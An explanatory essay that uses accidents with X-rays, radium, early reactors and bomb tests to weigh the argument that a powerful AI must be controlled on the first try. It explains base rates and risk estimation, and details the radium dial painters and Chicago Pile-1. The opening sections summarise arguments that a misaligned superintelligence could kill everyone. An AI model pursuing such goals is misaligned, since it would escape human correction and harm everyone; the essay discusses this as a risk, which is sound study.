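# Safety failures in radiation, nuclear power and spaceflight, and what they say about controlling a powerful technology on the first attempt

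## The argument from past accidents and how a failure rate is measured

Engineers made most earlier technologies safe by letting them fail, finding out why, and correcting the fault. This method could not work for a technology whose first serious failure left nobody able to correct anything. Anyone who proposes to build one therefore has reason to ask how often people have controlled a powerful technology on the first attempt. People who make the argument from past accidents usually look for the answer in the history of X-rays and radium, nuclear reactors and bombs, and spacecraft.

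People who worry about artificial intelligence have used the argument from past accidents since the early 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, named Chernobyl and Bhopal among the hazards that taught people caution by trial and error, and argued that habits learned this way fail against a threat to the whole species, which offers no chance to learn from a mistake. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote on a public radio site, in NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us* (2017), that people messed up with fire and then invented the fire extinguisher, and messed up with cars and then invented the seat belt, but cannot safely learn that way with nuclear weapons or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task). Michael Nielsen opened a talk on superintelligence, *Which Future?* (2026), with a 1954 bomb test that far exceeded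 its designers' forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has pressed the argument hardest, compares AI with two lost Mars probes, the Maginot Line and the Chernobyl reactor in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). A reader's comment on that essay quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who objects that having to succeed on the first critical try does not mean being unable to learn anything beforehand.

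A first critical try is the first attempt at which nobody could recover from failure, even if people had learned from safer attempts before it. The phrase comes from MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky first posted in 2022. There, the attempt is running an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky grants that developers can first gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but those tests differ from the critical try because people would survive a failure. Yudkowsky compares relying on them to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, which is a poor test.

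"Critical" here describes how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. A first parachute jump is critical for the jumper, though nearly all jumpers live. A try can also be critical for some people and not for others. When a space agency loses a probe, that mission is over, but the agency can build another and the rest of humanity is hardly affected. Every accident in the historical record is limited in this way, because someone survived to record it. The record can show how often people got a reactor or a spacecraft right when that one machine allowed no second chance, but it is a separate question whether that rate carries over to a case with no survivors.

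### Choosing what to count

To turn stories of past accidents into evidence, one needs a base rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail in a defined set of past cases. The set chosen for comparison with a new case is called the reference class. Anyone calculating the rate must decide what counts as a failure and what counts as an opportunity, and these choices can change the result a great deal.

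Suppose a country has built 100 reactors to five designs and run each for 20 years, for a total of 2,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Each reactor generates 10 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly what a large modern plant delivers. Two of the reactors, of different designs, have suffered core damage, meaning overheating that damages or melts the fuel, whether or not radioactivity escapes.

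| Denominator | Opportunities | Failure rate | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs | 5 | 2 in 5 (40%) | Judging a new kind of reactor |
| Machines | 100 | 2 in 100 (2%) | Judging one plant over 20 years |
| Reactor-years | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Forecasting next year's accidents |
| Energy | 20,000 TWh | 1 per 10,000 TWh | Comparing with coal or wind |

All four rates are correct. If the country now runs the same fleet for another 20 years without an accident, the rates per reactor-year and per terawatt-hour fall by half, while the rate per design stays at 40%. The rate per design is the most relevant to an argument about first attempts, but it is also based on the fewest cases.

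A rate per reactor-year also looks different when multiplied by the number of reactors in a fleet. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, calculated that with 400 reactors, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means a major accident every 25 years, and a rate of 1 in a million means one every 2,500 years. Dividing the cost of accidents by the electricity generated can make the same hazard look small. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, assumed a €1,000 billion disaster once in 100,000 reactor-years and got a cost of about €1 per megawatt-hour, compared with several tens of euros for generation.

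The numerator of a failure rate, like the denominator, depends on what is counted. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) surveys the historical data and cites one list of nine commercial reactors whose cores had partly melted by 2010, and another of 67 nuclear accidents, many of them of other kinds. Counting only the worst disasters gives two, Chernobyl and Fukushima. A broad definition gives more data and so a steadier estimate, but of something milder than the event people fear. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque counted core melts, with or without a release of radioactivity, and chose to treat the three melted reactors at Fukushima as one accident rather than three.

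Soon after Fukushima, two French writers, an engineer and an economist, mistook an expected number of accidents for a probability. They divided four reactor explosions (one at Chernobyl, three at Fukushima) by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years. They got 1.22 and declared an accident in Europe a certainty. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque rejected the method because no probability can exceed one. An expected number of accidents can, however, and 1.22 makes sense as one. If accidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.22), or about 70%. That is still alarming, but it depends on counting Fukushima as three accidents.

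### Estimating from few failures

If a rocket has failed k times in n launches, the obvious estimate of its failure rate is k/n. Serious accidents are rare, so k is usually tiny and chance can change the estimate a lot. Two failures in 50 launches give an estimate of 4%, and one more would raise it to 6%. With two failures, the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, and a rocket with a true failure rate at either end of that range would sometimes fail twice in 50 launches by chance.

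With no failures, the estimate k/n is zero, which isn't credible. Statisticians instead work out how high the true failure rate p could be before a clean record would be surprising. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This result is called the "rule of three". If there are no failures in n trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 60 launches without a loss, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. A rocket that fails on average once in 20 flights has a nearly 5% chance of flying 60 times without a loss.

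*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting new operations with no deaths, but only for series of more than 30. The rule is less accurate for smaller series. For ten trials, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate. For a single best guess, an older formula from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance of failure on the next trial at (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of failures in n trials. The formula adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, which follows from treating every possible failure rate as equally likely at the outset. Two failures in 50 launches give 3/52, or 5.8%, and no failures in 60 give 1/62, or 1.6%. After a single successful launch the estimate is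 one in three, and before any launch it is one in two. That last figure comes entirely from the starting assumption, so a 50% chance of failure quoted on these grounds for a machine without precedent is not a measurement.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses a medical example to show how much the starting assumption (the "prior") matters when there are no failures. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent is given to 167 patients, and none has a reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent. Laplace's formula gives 0.6%. Winkler and colleagues started instead from the old agent's record and assumed they were 95% sure that the new agent was less than five times as risky. Their best estimate was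 0.022%, with an upper bound of 0.11%. All three methods use the same 167 patients, but only the last treats the old agent as a guide to the new one. Whether it is a fair guide is another case of the dispute over reference classes. That dispute is hard to settle for a wholly new kind of machine, because people disagree about which older machine, if any, is a fair comparison.

Using the ceiling in every calculation can understate a risk, as a case from Winkler and colleagues shows. A newborn tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the doctor uses the rule of three for the test's false-alarm rate, the child's chance of being ill comes out at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using the researchers' own estimate of that rate. The higher assumed false-alarm rate makes the positive result weaker evidence of illness. When a calculation multiplies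 several such ceilings together, the result is also much more pessimistic than the stated 5% suggests, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*.

All these formulas assume that every trial has the same odds of failure and that no trial influences the next. Accident records seldom meet both conditions. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque doubted that the record for reactors meets either. The accident rate appeared to fall over the decades, and the years were not independent because most of the reactors running in one year were still running the next.

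### Calculating what nobody can count

Suppose a regulator wants proof that a reactor design suffers core damage less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, proving this from operating experience would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 750 years for a fleet of 400 reactors. Engineers therefore use a probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts and the ways their failures combine. They can cheaply test a part such as a pump hundreds of times and measure its failure rate by counting the failures.

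A plant might have two emergency pumps, each of which can cool the reactor alone but fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. (If the plant needed both pumps, cooling would fail about 2% of the time, nearly the sum of the two probabilities.) If the plant loses its normal cooling and needs the pumps once in ten years, the calculated rate of core damage is 0.1 × 0.0001, or one per 100,000 reactor-years, which is the regulator's target.

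Suppose both pumps are in the same basement, and that a flood there stops both of them once in every 1,000 occasions when the plant needs them. The chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and core damage would be expected once in roughly 9,000 reactor-years. Each pump still starts about 99 times in 100, but their failures are no longer independent. An engineer who finds that the first pump has failed should now expect the second to have failed about one time in ten, where the original calculation assumed one in a hundred. Adding a third pump in the same basement would hardly help, since the flood alone keeps the chance of total failure at 1 in 1,000, but moving one pump uphill would help a great deal.

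Real assessments follow many such paths through a diagram called an event tree, which forks wherever something can work or fail. Lévêque's example is an earthquake, followed by a wave that breaches the sea wall, the loss of emergency power, failed cooling, a melted core and a release of radioactivity. Each step has a conditional probability, which is its probability given everything that has already gone wrong. Analysts multiply the probabilities along each path, add up the results, and may assign a cost to each outcome. In a large 1995 European study, a melted core had an 80% chance of staying sealed inside the containment building, at a cost of €431 million, and a 20% chance of releasing radioactivity, at a cost of €83 billion. The average cost, weighted by probability, is about €17 billion, almost all of it from the less likely outcome.

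A tree includes only the branches that the engineers who drew it thought of. The core-melt probability in that study came from early work by the French utility EDF, which later cut its figure to a tenth. Lévêque points out that neither version allowed for earthquakes or floods. Still, drawing the tree can teach engineers things they would not learn from the final number. In the 1970s, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the first large assessment. It drew attention to small leaks in the cooling system, which engineers had largely disregarded, and to operators, who could halt a chain of faults or make it worse.

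### Chain reactions and dose

The nuclear cases involve three terms from physics. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus may split, giving off energy and two or three more neutrons, which may split further nuclei. This is a nuclear chain reaction. Its course depends on the multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Below 1, the reaction dies out. At exactly 1, it sustains itself at a steady rate, and physicists call the reactor "critical", which is unrelated to the meaning of "critical" in "first critical try".

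When the factor is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially, and the danger is that it can grow too fast to control. At a factor of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that this doubling took two minutes in the first reactor, or about a tenth of a second per generation. Growth was this slow because it depended on the small share of neutrons, under 1%, that emerge seconds or longer after the nucleus splits. Once the factor exceeds 1 by about 0.65%, the reaction is "prompt critical", meaning it can grow without these delayed neutrons. Each generation then lasts a thousandth of a second or less, so the reaction grows too fast for people or machinery to control.

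Radiation dose is the energy that each kilogram of tissue absorbs, and the sievert weights that energy by the biological harm the type of radiation does. Natural sources give most people 2 or 3 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year, and several sieverts at once can kill. Analysts add up the doses across a population in person-sieverts. As Lévêque explains, this measure counts 20,000 people who receive one millisievert each the same as 20 people who receive one sievert each. That makes sense only if harm is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold. Scientists dispute this assumption at low doses, and estimates of the deaths from a reactor accident depend heavily on it.

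## X-rays and radium, 1895 to 1941

The German physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within months doctors, photographers and showmen were using them. Nobody could see or feel the rays, and a burn usually appeared days after the exposure that caused it. In the first half of 1896 experimenters reported reddened skin, sore eyes and hair loss, but some blamed the electrical equipment. Later that year the American engineer Elihu Thomson tested whether the rays were responsible by holding his little finger near an X-ray tube for half an hour a day. The finger looked normal for about a week, then swelled and blistered.

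Clarence Dally, a glassblower who worked for Thomas Edison, tested X-ray tubes by putting his own hands in the beam. He developed burns and then cancer, surgeons amputated both his arms, and he died in October 1904 at 39. He was probably the first person to die from X-rays, and Edison gave up working on them. By then William Rollins, a Boston dentist, had shown that X-rays could kill guinea pigs and had advised users to enclose the tube in lead. Many carried on without shielding. Walter Dodd, a Boston radiologist, had more than 50 operations for X-ray damage before dying of cancer in 1916.

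In 1936 the German Röntgen Society put up a memorial in Hamburg to the X-ray and radium workers of all nations who had died from their work. It carried 169 names at first and roughly 360 by 1959. It is not possible to calculate a death rate from these counts, because nobody knows how many people had worked with radiation unprotected, and the memorial lists only people whose deaths colleagues recognised as caused by radiation.

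Radium, which Marie and Pierre Curie discovered in 1898, also burned people. In 1901 the physicist Henri Becquerel got a burn from a tube of radium in his waistcoat pocket, and Pierre Curie deliberately burned his own arm to confirm the cause. Marie Curie handled radium for decades and ran mobile X-ray units in the First World War. She died in July 1934 of aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Radiation very likely caused it, though it is less clear whether the source was radium or X-rays. French officials who examined her coffin in 1995 found too little radium to explain the illness and suspected the wartime X-rays.

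Nobody could have warned Curie in 1898 that radium might harm her blood. When government doctors began a study of the radium staff at the US Bureau of Standards in 1922, they already expected to find anemia and low white-cell counts, and called such changes "well-recognized" (Coursey, 2022, *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*).

### Radium inside the body

Many people who sold radium as a medicine believed in it. The Standard Chemical Company of Pittsburgh, the largest American producer, ran a laboratory to find uses for it. The laboratory's director, Frederick Proescher, injected 34 people and reported in 1913 and 1914 that patients tolerated up to 1,000 microcuries well. (One microcurie is the activity of a millionth of a gram of radium.) He put the lethal dose at 60,000. Rowland (1994), in *Radium in Humans*, estimates that a woman injected with 1,000 microcuries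 has a 30 to 50% chance of developing a bone or head cancer. These cancers appear five to fifty or more years after the injection, so Proescher's patients had not had time to develop them when he reported his results.

The American Medical Association approved radium medicines in 1914 and withdrew its approval only in 1932, the year the businessman Eben Byers died after drinking some 1,400 bottles of Radithor, a brand of radium water. Doctors also took radium themselves. Findley John, a Midwestern physician, swallowed about 1,000 microcuries and gave his wife about 200. Researchers later traced 29 of John's patients and found that five had developed bone cancer and one had developed cancer of the mastoid, the bone behind the ear.

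Luminous paint was another product of the radium industry. Sabin von Sochocky, a physician in New York, mixed a little radium with zinc sulfide, which glows when alpha particles from the radium strike it. Around 1917 his company in Orange, New Jersey, later called the US Radium Corporation, employed as many as 250 young women to paint watch and instrument dials. They drew their brushes to a point with their lips to paint fine numerals. *Radium Dial Workers* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a group of 3,276 American painters and handlers, 37.5% of whom were teenagers when first hired.

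Frederick Flinn, a Columbia University professor working for the company, tried to measure how much paint a woman might swallow. He went to a factory where the painters pointed their brushes on cloths, collected a week's worth of the cloths, and calculated that each woman would have swallowed up to 500 milligrams of paint a day if she had used her mouth instead. At the lower of two estimates of the paint's strength, this amounts to 2.5 microcuries of radium a day, or 625 in a year of 250 working days. An adult's gut absorbs about a fifth of the radium swallowed, so about 125 microcuries could enter the blood in a year.

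Radium is in the same column of the periodic table as calcium, and the body builds it into bone in much the same way. The alpha particles it emits travel less than a tenth of a millimetre in tissue, so the skin mostly stops them when the radium is outside the body, but radium in bone irradiates the living cells next to it. Researchers worked out how long it stays there from patients at an Illinois mental hospital whom doctors had injected with known amounts. The fraction left after t days was about 0.54 × t^(−0.52), which gives 2.5% after a year and 0.5% after 25 years. Radium-226 has a half-life of 1,600 years, so whatever stays in the skeleton keeps emitting at almost full strength for the rest of a person's life.

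### What the companies knew

When dial painting began, managers had no earlier cases of sick painters to learn from, but they had some reason to be careful. Elizabeth Hughes, a physicist who moved from the Bureau of Standards to the New Jersey company in 1920, later testified that the Bureau taught its staff about the dangers and gave them forceps and lead shields. But those precautions were against burns and gamma rays. According to Coursey, even the doctors who studied the Bureau's staff did not realise that swallowed radium would lodge in bone.

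One painter remembered that von Sochocky, who invented the paint, told her in 1918 not to put the brush in her mouth because it would make her sick. Martinez and colleagues repeat the story from Kate Moore's book on the painters, and add that in 1919 managers handed out cloths for shaping the brushes, then took them away because they wasted paint. The painter recalled the remark long afterwards, so it is weak evidence of what von Sochocky knew. If her memory is accurate, he suspected harm five years before anyone put it in writing.

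In January 1923 Martin Szamatolski, a consulting chemist for New Jersey's labor department, gave the first written warning that radium was the likely cause of the painters' illness. The dentist Theodor Blum described "radium jaw", a destructive infection of the jawbone, in a painter. In 1924 the company asked Cecil Drinker and colleagues at Harvard to inspect the plant. Drinker found that dust from the workroom glowed in the dark, as did the women's hair, faces and underclothes, according to a history by the Nuclear Museum. The Harvard group named radium as the probable cause in its report that June. The company, facing lawsuits, had the group delay publication until 1925.

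The company then hired Flinn, who concluded in 1926 that dial painting posed no industrial hazard. He changed his mind over the next two years, after a Connecticut painter died with about 100 microcuries in her body. Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, and colleagues had already reported in 1925 that they had detected gamma rays from living painters and, in their breath, radon, the gas that radium produces as it decays. The company's president did not mention Martland in a 1928 letter to New York's health commissioner, which Rowland reprints in part. He complained that the company had kindly given work to people unfit for other jobs, and that the public now blamed radium for all their ailments.

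Grace Fryer, who had left the plant in 1920, sued with four other former painters in 1927. Hughes tested their breath with an electroscope, an instrument that loses its charge faster when radiation is present, and it discharged at least twice as fast as normal for all five. The company's experts held a detector two or three feet from the women and found nothing. Hughes then had each woman breathe onto a zinc sulfide screen, and in every case alpha particles made flashes that were visible under a microscope. The company settled in June 1928 without admitting liability. That November its scientists tested the women again with help from the physicist Gioacchino Failla, who concluded that all five were radioactive.

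The president also wrote that the company had "a perfect defense", partly because the women had sued too late. New Jersey's time limit for such claims had run out before most of the women knew they were ill. The law was written for injuries that appear immediately, so it gave the company little reason to look for injuries that develop slowly.

In Illinois, the Radium Dial Company told a federal investigator in 1925 that it was practically impossible to stop its painters from pointing their brushes with their lips. Jordan Friedman reports on the History website that the painters were already being screened for radium poisoning that year, and that the company kept the results from them. The state's industrial commission eventually awarded Catherine Donohue and fourteen others about $10,000 in total. Donohue died in 1938, aged 35, a few months after the decision.

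### Counting the cancers

If we count by technology, X-rays and radium both failed on the first attempt, since each injured or killed some of its first users. The failure rate per person is much lower. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago spent decades tracing painters, patients and chemists and measuring the radium in their bodies, sometimes after exhuming them. Rowland, who had directed the Argonne center, counts 64 people with bone sarcomas (cancers of the bone itself) among the 2,383 measured, or 2.7%. He counts 32 with cancers of the sinuses or mastoid, where radon collects in air spaces. Including people who were never measured, the totals are 85 people with bone sarcomas and 37 with sinus or mastoid cancers among 6,675. Five people had both.

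These rates depend on who was studied, since researchers often found and measured people because of their symptoms. In one analysis, 42 of 1,468 female painters (2.9%) had bone sarcomas. Among the 1,257 who had lived at least two years after their first measurement, 13 (1.0%) did. Restricting the analysis to these women removes those who were measured because they had cancer, but it also excludes many real victims.

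The lowest intake in anyone with a bone sarcoma was 100 microcuries, in a woman who started painting in 1918 and was diagnosed 63 years later, in 1981. This measure counts only radium that reached the blood and gives extra weight to radium-228, a more damaging form used in some paints. None of the 2,101 people with lower intakes had the disease. By the rule of three, this puts their average risk below about 1 in 700. But many of them had taken in very little radium, so this average is a poor guide to the risk at 90 microcuries.

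Head cancers are rarer, and the evidence on them is less clear. The lowest recorded intake among people who developed them is 26 microcuries, in a man whose father gave him radium water when he was a boy, but Rowland thinks this figure is too low because growing bones shed radium. The next lowest is 78 microcuries. Robley Evans, the physicist who led the MIT work, proposed a "practical threshold" of 10 grays (joules per kilogram) to the skeleton, reasoning that the smaller the dose, the longer a cancer takes to appear, until the delay exceeds a human lifetime. But the person with an intake of 78 microcuries had a calculated dose of only 8.6 grays.

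Other scientists doubted that any dose was free of risk. One of them, Goss, calculated that if risk were proportional to dose, 3.4 cancers would be expected among 406 people with low doses. Doctors had seen none. Under that assumption, chance would produce no cancers about 3% of the time, which Goss did not think was enough to reject it. Rowland's last analysis found that a threshold at 79 microcuries fitted the bone cancers as well as a steeply rising curve did. The data on the painters show that the risk falls very fast at low doses, but there were too few painters to determine whether it reaches zero.

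The two recognised cancers also do not account for all the harm. Some of the earliest painters died of anemia or infection before a cancer could develop, and before anyone began a systematic study. In *Malignancy from Radium*, Loutit (1970) re-examined Martland's early cases and argued that large doses had also caused leukemia and other cancers of the marrow. A later count of 2,696 female dial workers found nine leukemias where about eight were expected, but it would have included few of the women who died young with the largest doses. Breast cancer was more common than expected among the painters, and Rowland could not explain why.

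Most of the women who survived the first years lived about as long as their neighbours. Among 1,301 who started before 1930, researchers counted 724 deaths from causes other than radium-induced bone and head cancers, against 755 expected. Those cancers shortened life by an average of 1.8 years across the group. Rowland found it remarkable that so few people had suffered significant damage. No one hired after 1925, when the industry was giving up lip-pointing, had developed either cancer from radium by the time he wrote.

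The doses behind these comparisons may change. Martinez and colleagues are now following deaths in the group of 3,276 through 2019 and recalculating how much radiation each organ received. *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry* (Martinez, Jokisch and colleagues, 2025) describes the case of a woman who began painting in Ottawa, Illinois, at 15 and later had both a bone cancer and a mastoid cancer. Argonne had estimated the dose to her bone at 47 grays. The new estimate is 7.3 grays, because the researchers used all eight measurements of her body instead of one and modelled her as a teenager, who absorbs and keeps more radium than an adult. They warn that the two figures are hard to compare because they refer to different parts of the bone. Still, if other doses fall in the same way, smaller doses caused the same cancers, so radium was more dangerous per gray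 than the old figures imply.

### From first injury to exposure limit

A British committee published the first widely used recommendations for X-ray and radium workers in 1921. In 1928 an international congress in Stockholm agreed on a unit of X-ray exposure, the röntgen, and its protection committee recommended lead shielding, shorter hours and long holidays, but set no dose limit. In 1934 the committee set a limit of 0.2 röntgen a day, aiming to prevent visible damage to skin and blood. This is about 2 millisieverts, roughly the dose a person receives from natural sources in a year. A person working at the limit could receive some 500 millisieverts a year, 25 times the average that international guidelines now allow.

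Deaths among British radiologists are one measure of how well such rules worked. A lecture note, *Mortality of British radiologists*, describes 2,698 men in four groups by date of entry, chosen to match the exposure limits of the time. Of these men, 1,198 had died by 1997, including 228 from cancer. *100 years of observation on British radiologists* (Berrington and colleagues, 2001) compares the radiologists with other doctors, who are a better comparison group than the general public because doctors tend to be healthier.

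Men who joined a radiological society before 1921 died of cancer at a rate 75% above that of other doctors. Those who joined later had about the expected number of cancer deaths overall, but their risk rose with time since registration, reaching a 41% excess after 40 years. The researchers attributed this to radiation exposure among men who joined between 1921 and 1954. They found no excess in those who joined after 1954. American radiologists who graduated after 1940 show no raised risk either, according to ecancer's *Radiologists do not face elevated risk of radiation related mortality*. The improvement took two generations, and men who followed the rules of the 1920s and 1930s were probably still getting too much radiation.

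Setting a limit for radium inside the body required a reliable way to measure it in a living person. Evans developed one in the 1930s by adding the radon a person breathed out to the amount that decayed inside the body, which he detected from gamma rays. In 1941 a US committee that included Evans, Martland, Flinn and Failla reviewed 27 people. The seven with 0.5 microcuries or less left in their bodies had no symptoms, and all 20 with 1.2 or more did. The committee set the limit at 0.1 microcuries. Coursey reports that the members chose a level they would have accepted for their own wives and daughters, though they left this reasoning out of the published handbook. The limit also had a margin of safety that these figures don't show, because it applied from the first day, while the 27 had carried radium for many years and had once had far more of it. It later served as the starting point for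 plutonium limits in the wartime bomb project, but it could not prevent sudden bursts of radiation like those that killed two physicists at Los Alamos.

| Hazard | First known injury or death | First protective step | First numerical limit | Injury to limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1896 | 1921 (British recommendations) | 1934 (international) | 38 years |
| Radium in the body | 1922 (a dial painter) | About 1925 (bans on lip-pointing) | 1941 (US) | 19 years |

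Some of this delay was unavoidable. Nobody could set an international dose limit for X-rays before there was an agreed unit. But users could have shielded their tubes 20 years before the British committee told them to, since Rollins had explained how in 1901. With radium, the earliest bone cancer appeared five years after first exposure, so even a company that watched its painters closely would have seen no cases at first. Animal tests might also have misled the company. Evans and colleagues found in 1944 that rats needed 150 times as much radium for their weight as people did to develop the same chronic symptoms.

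The delay after January 1923 is much harder to excuse. Rowland lists 24 dial painters with head cancers, and ten of them first painted in 1923 or later. So did eight of the 18 painters who got bone cancer but never had their radium levels measured. Several of these women worked in Illinois, where managers may not have heard of a chemist's suspicions in New Jersey until newspapers covered the story in 1925. Stopping the painters from putting brushes in their mouths would have removed most of the danger and required no new science.

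## The first chain reactions and bomb tests

The physicists who built Chicago Pile-1, the first nuclear reactor, controlled it on the first attempt. Unlike the first users of X-rays and radium, who could not measure the danger before it injured them, they could measure how close they were to losing control. Like the first Moon landing, the pile counts against the claim that people never control a dangerous technology the first time. Over the next two decades, other people working with chain reactions failed, some fatally, although they knew far more physics than the pile's builders had.

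Enrico Fermi's team stacked the pile in a squash court at the University of Chicago in late 1942. It contained almost 400 tons of graphite, over six tons of uranium metal and 34 tons of uranium oxide. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium nuclei, and cadmium rods absorbed neutrons to limit the reaction. The pile had no radiation shield or cooling. The US Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes official historians who called it a gamble to run "a possibly catastrophic experiment" in a crowded city.

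Fermi had calculated that the reaction would not run away, and he checked the calculation as the pile grew. A few uranium nuclei split on their own, so even a subcritical pile contains some neutrons. The chain reaction multiplies them by 1/(1 − k), where k is the multiplication factor. At k = 0.9 there are 10 times as many neutrons as the source alone would supply, and at k = 0.99 there are 100 times as many. This multiple is hard to extrapolate because it rises so steeply near k = 1, but its inverse, 1 − k, falls smoothly to zero. As the team added layers, they measured the neutrons at the centre with indium foils, which neutrons make radioactive, and plotted the inverse of the foils' activity. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the plot clearly predicted the layer at which the pile would become critical.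 Laboratories still use the method.

On 2 December George Weil pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, as it must while k is below 1. Fermi correctly predicted every movement of the instruments, according to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*. Shortly before lunch an automatic safety rod slammed into the pile because someone had set its trigger too low. At 3:25 p.m. the count rose without levelling off. Fermi let the pile run at about half a watt for 28 minutes, then shut it down.

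The team had also prepared for Fermi to be wrong. Besides the automatic rod, a second rod hung from a rope that Norman Hilberry stood ready to cut with an axe, and a squad waited above the pile to flood it with a cadmium solution. Argonne National Laboratory reports that Hilberry later said he had felt "silly as hell" because everyone knew the science was right. By the last pull, Fermi had tested his predictions many times that day under conditions very close to the final ones.

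### Why the reaction grew slowly

Suppose k exceeds 1 by 0.1%, and each generation of neutrons lasts a millisecond. The number of neutrons then grows by 0.1% per generation, so it takes about 1,000 generations, or one second, to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). This time is called the reactor period, and in general it equals the neutron lifetime divided by k − 1.

Delayed neutrons make the average lifetime much longer. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from the decay of fission fragments, on average some 13 seconds after the nucleus splits. Averaged over all the neutrons, this delay adds 0.0065 × 13, or about 0.085 seconds, to a lifetime of 0.001 seconds. This rough average gives a period of almost a minute and a half, but treating the faster and slower delayed neutrons separately gives about a minute. So after one minute the power has grown by a factor of 2.7. Without delayed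 neutrons it would in theory have grown by a factor of e^60, or about 10^26, but the reactor would have destroyed itself long before then.

This protection ends when the reactor becomes prompt critical, at a k of about 1.0065. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons (those that emerge immediately) would alone give a k of only about 0.9945, so the reaction can't grow until the delayed ones emerge. At k = 1.01, the period is 0.3 seconds if a neutron lasts a millisecond. In a lump of bomb metal, where a neutron lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, the period at the same k is 3 microseconds. The Chernobyl reactor probably became prompt critical during the power surge that destroyed it in 1986.

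Chicago Pile-1 reached a multiplication factor of 1.0006, less than a tenth of the way from critical to prompt critical. It was lucky for its builders that fission releases some neutrons late, and they knew this in advance because physicists had discovered delayed neutrons in 1939. Without them, the pile's power would have doubled about every second instead of every two minutes, and the man standing by with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency control rod would have been little use.

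All the reactors running in early 1945 depended on delayed neutrons, as *Critical Assemblies* (2021) explains, but a bomb has to work on prompt neutrons alone. The closest thing to a small step towards that was Dragon, an experiment at Los Alamos, New Mexico, the laboratory that designed the bombs. A slug of uranium hydride fell through a nearly critical assembly and made it prompt critical for a fraction of a second. There was no equivalent for the plutonium bomb, which uses explosives to crush a metal core. The team rehearsed with inert metal and then exploded a complete device at the Trinity test in July 1945. It worked, and so did the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later, although nobody had exploded one of that design before. The theory had been much weaker a few years earlier. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports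 that the American programme spent two years on the idea of a slow-neutron bomb, which would have fizzled, until British scientists explained the problem.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. He raised the idea with colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct Los Alamos, told Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, about the concern. Emil Konopinski showed before the Trinity test that this could not happen, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), and hours before the test Fermi was jokingly taking bets on whether it would destroy the world. The best-known written version of the calculation, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin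 and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the test.

The three physicists compared how fast nitrogen reactions could heat very hot air with how fast that air would lose energy. Colliding nitrogen nuclei could react and release energy, but electrons in hot air also radiate energy away, and the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the burning dies out. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists assumed that the nuclei react every time they touch. They also assumed that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a generous figure, and that all of this energy stays where it is produced.

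Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees and roughly a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission explosion. Heating enough air to that temperature would take a bomb of over 1,000 cubic metres, and in a fireball that large the electrons would lose still more energy by scattering light.

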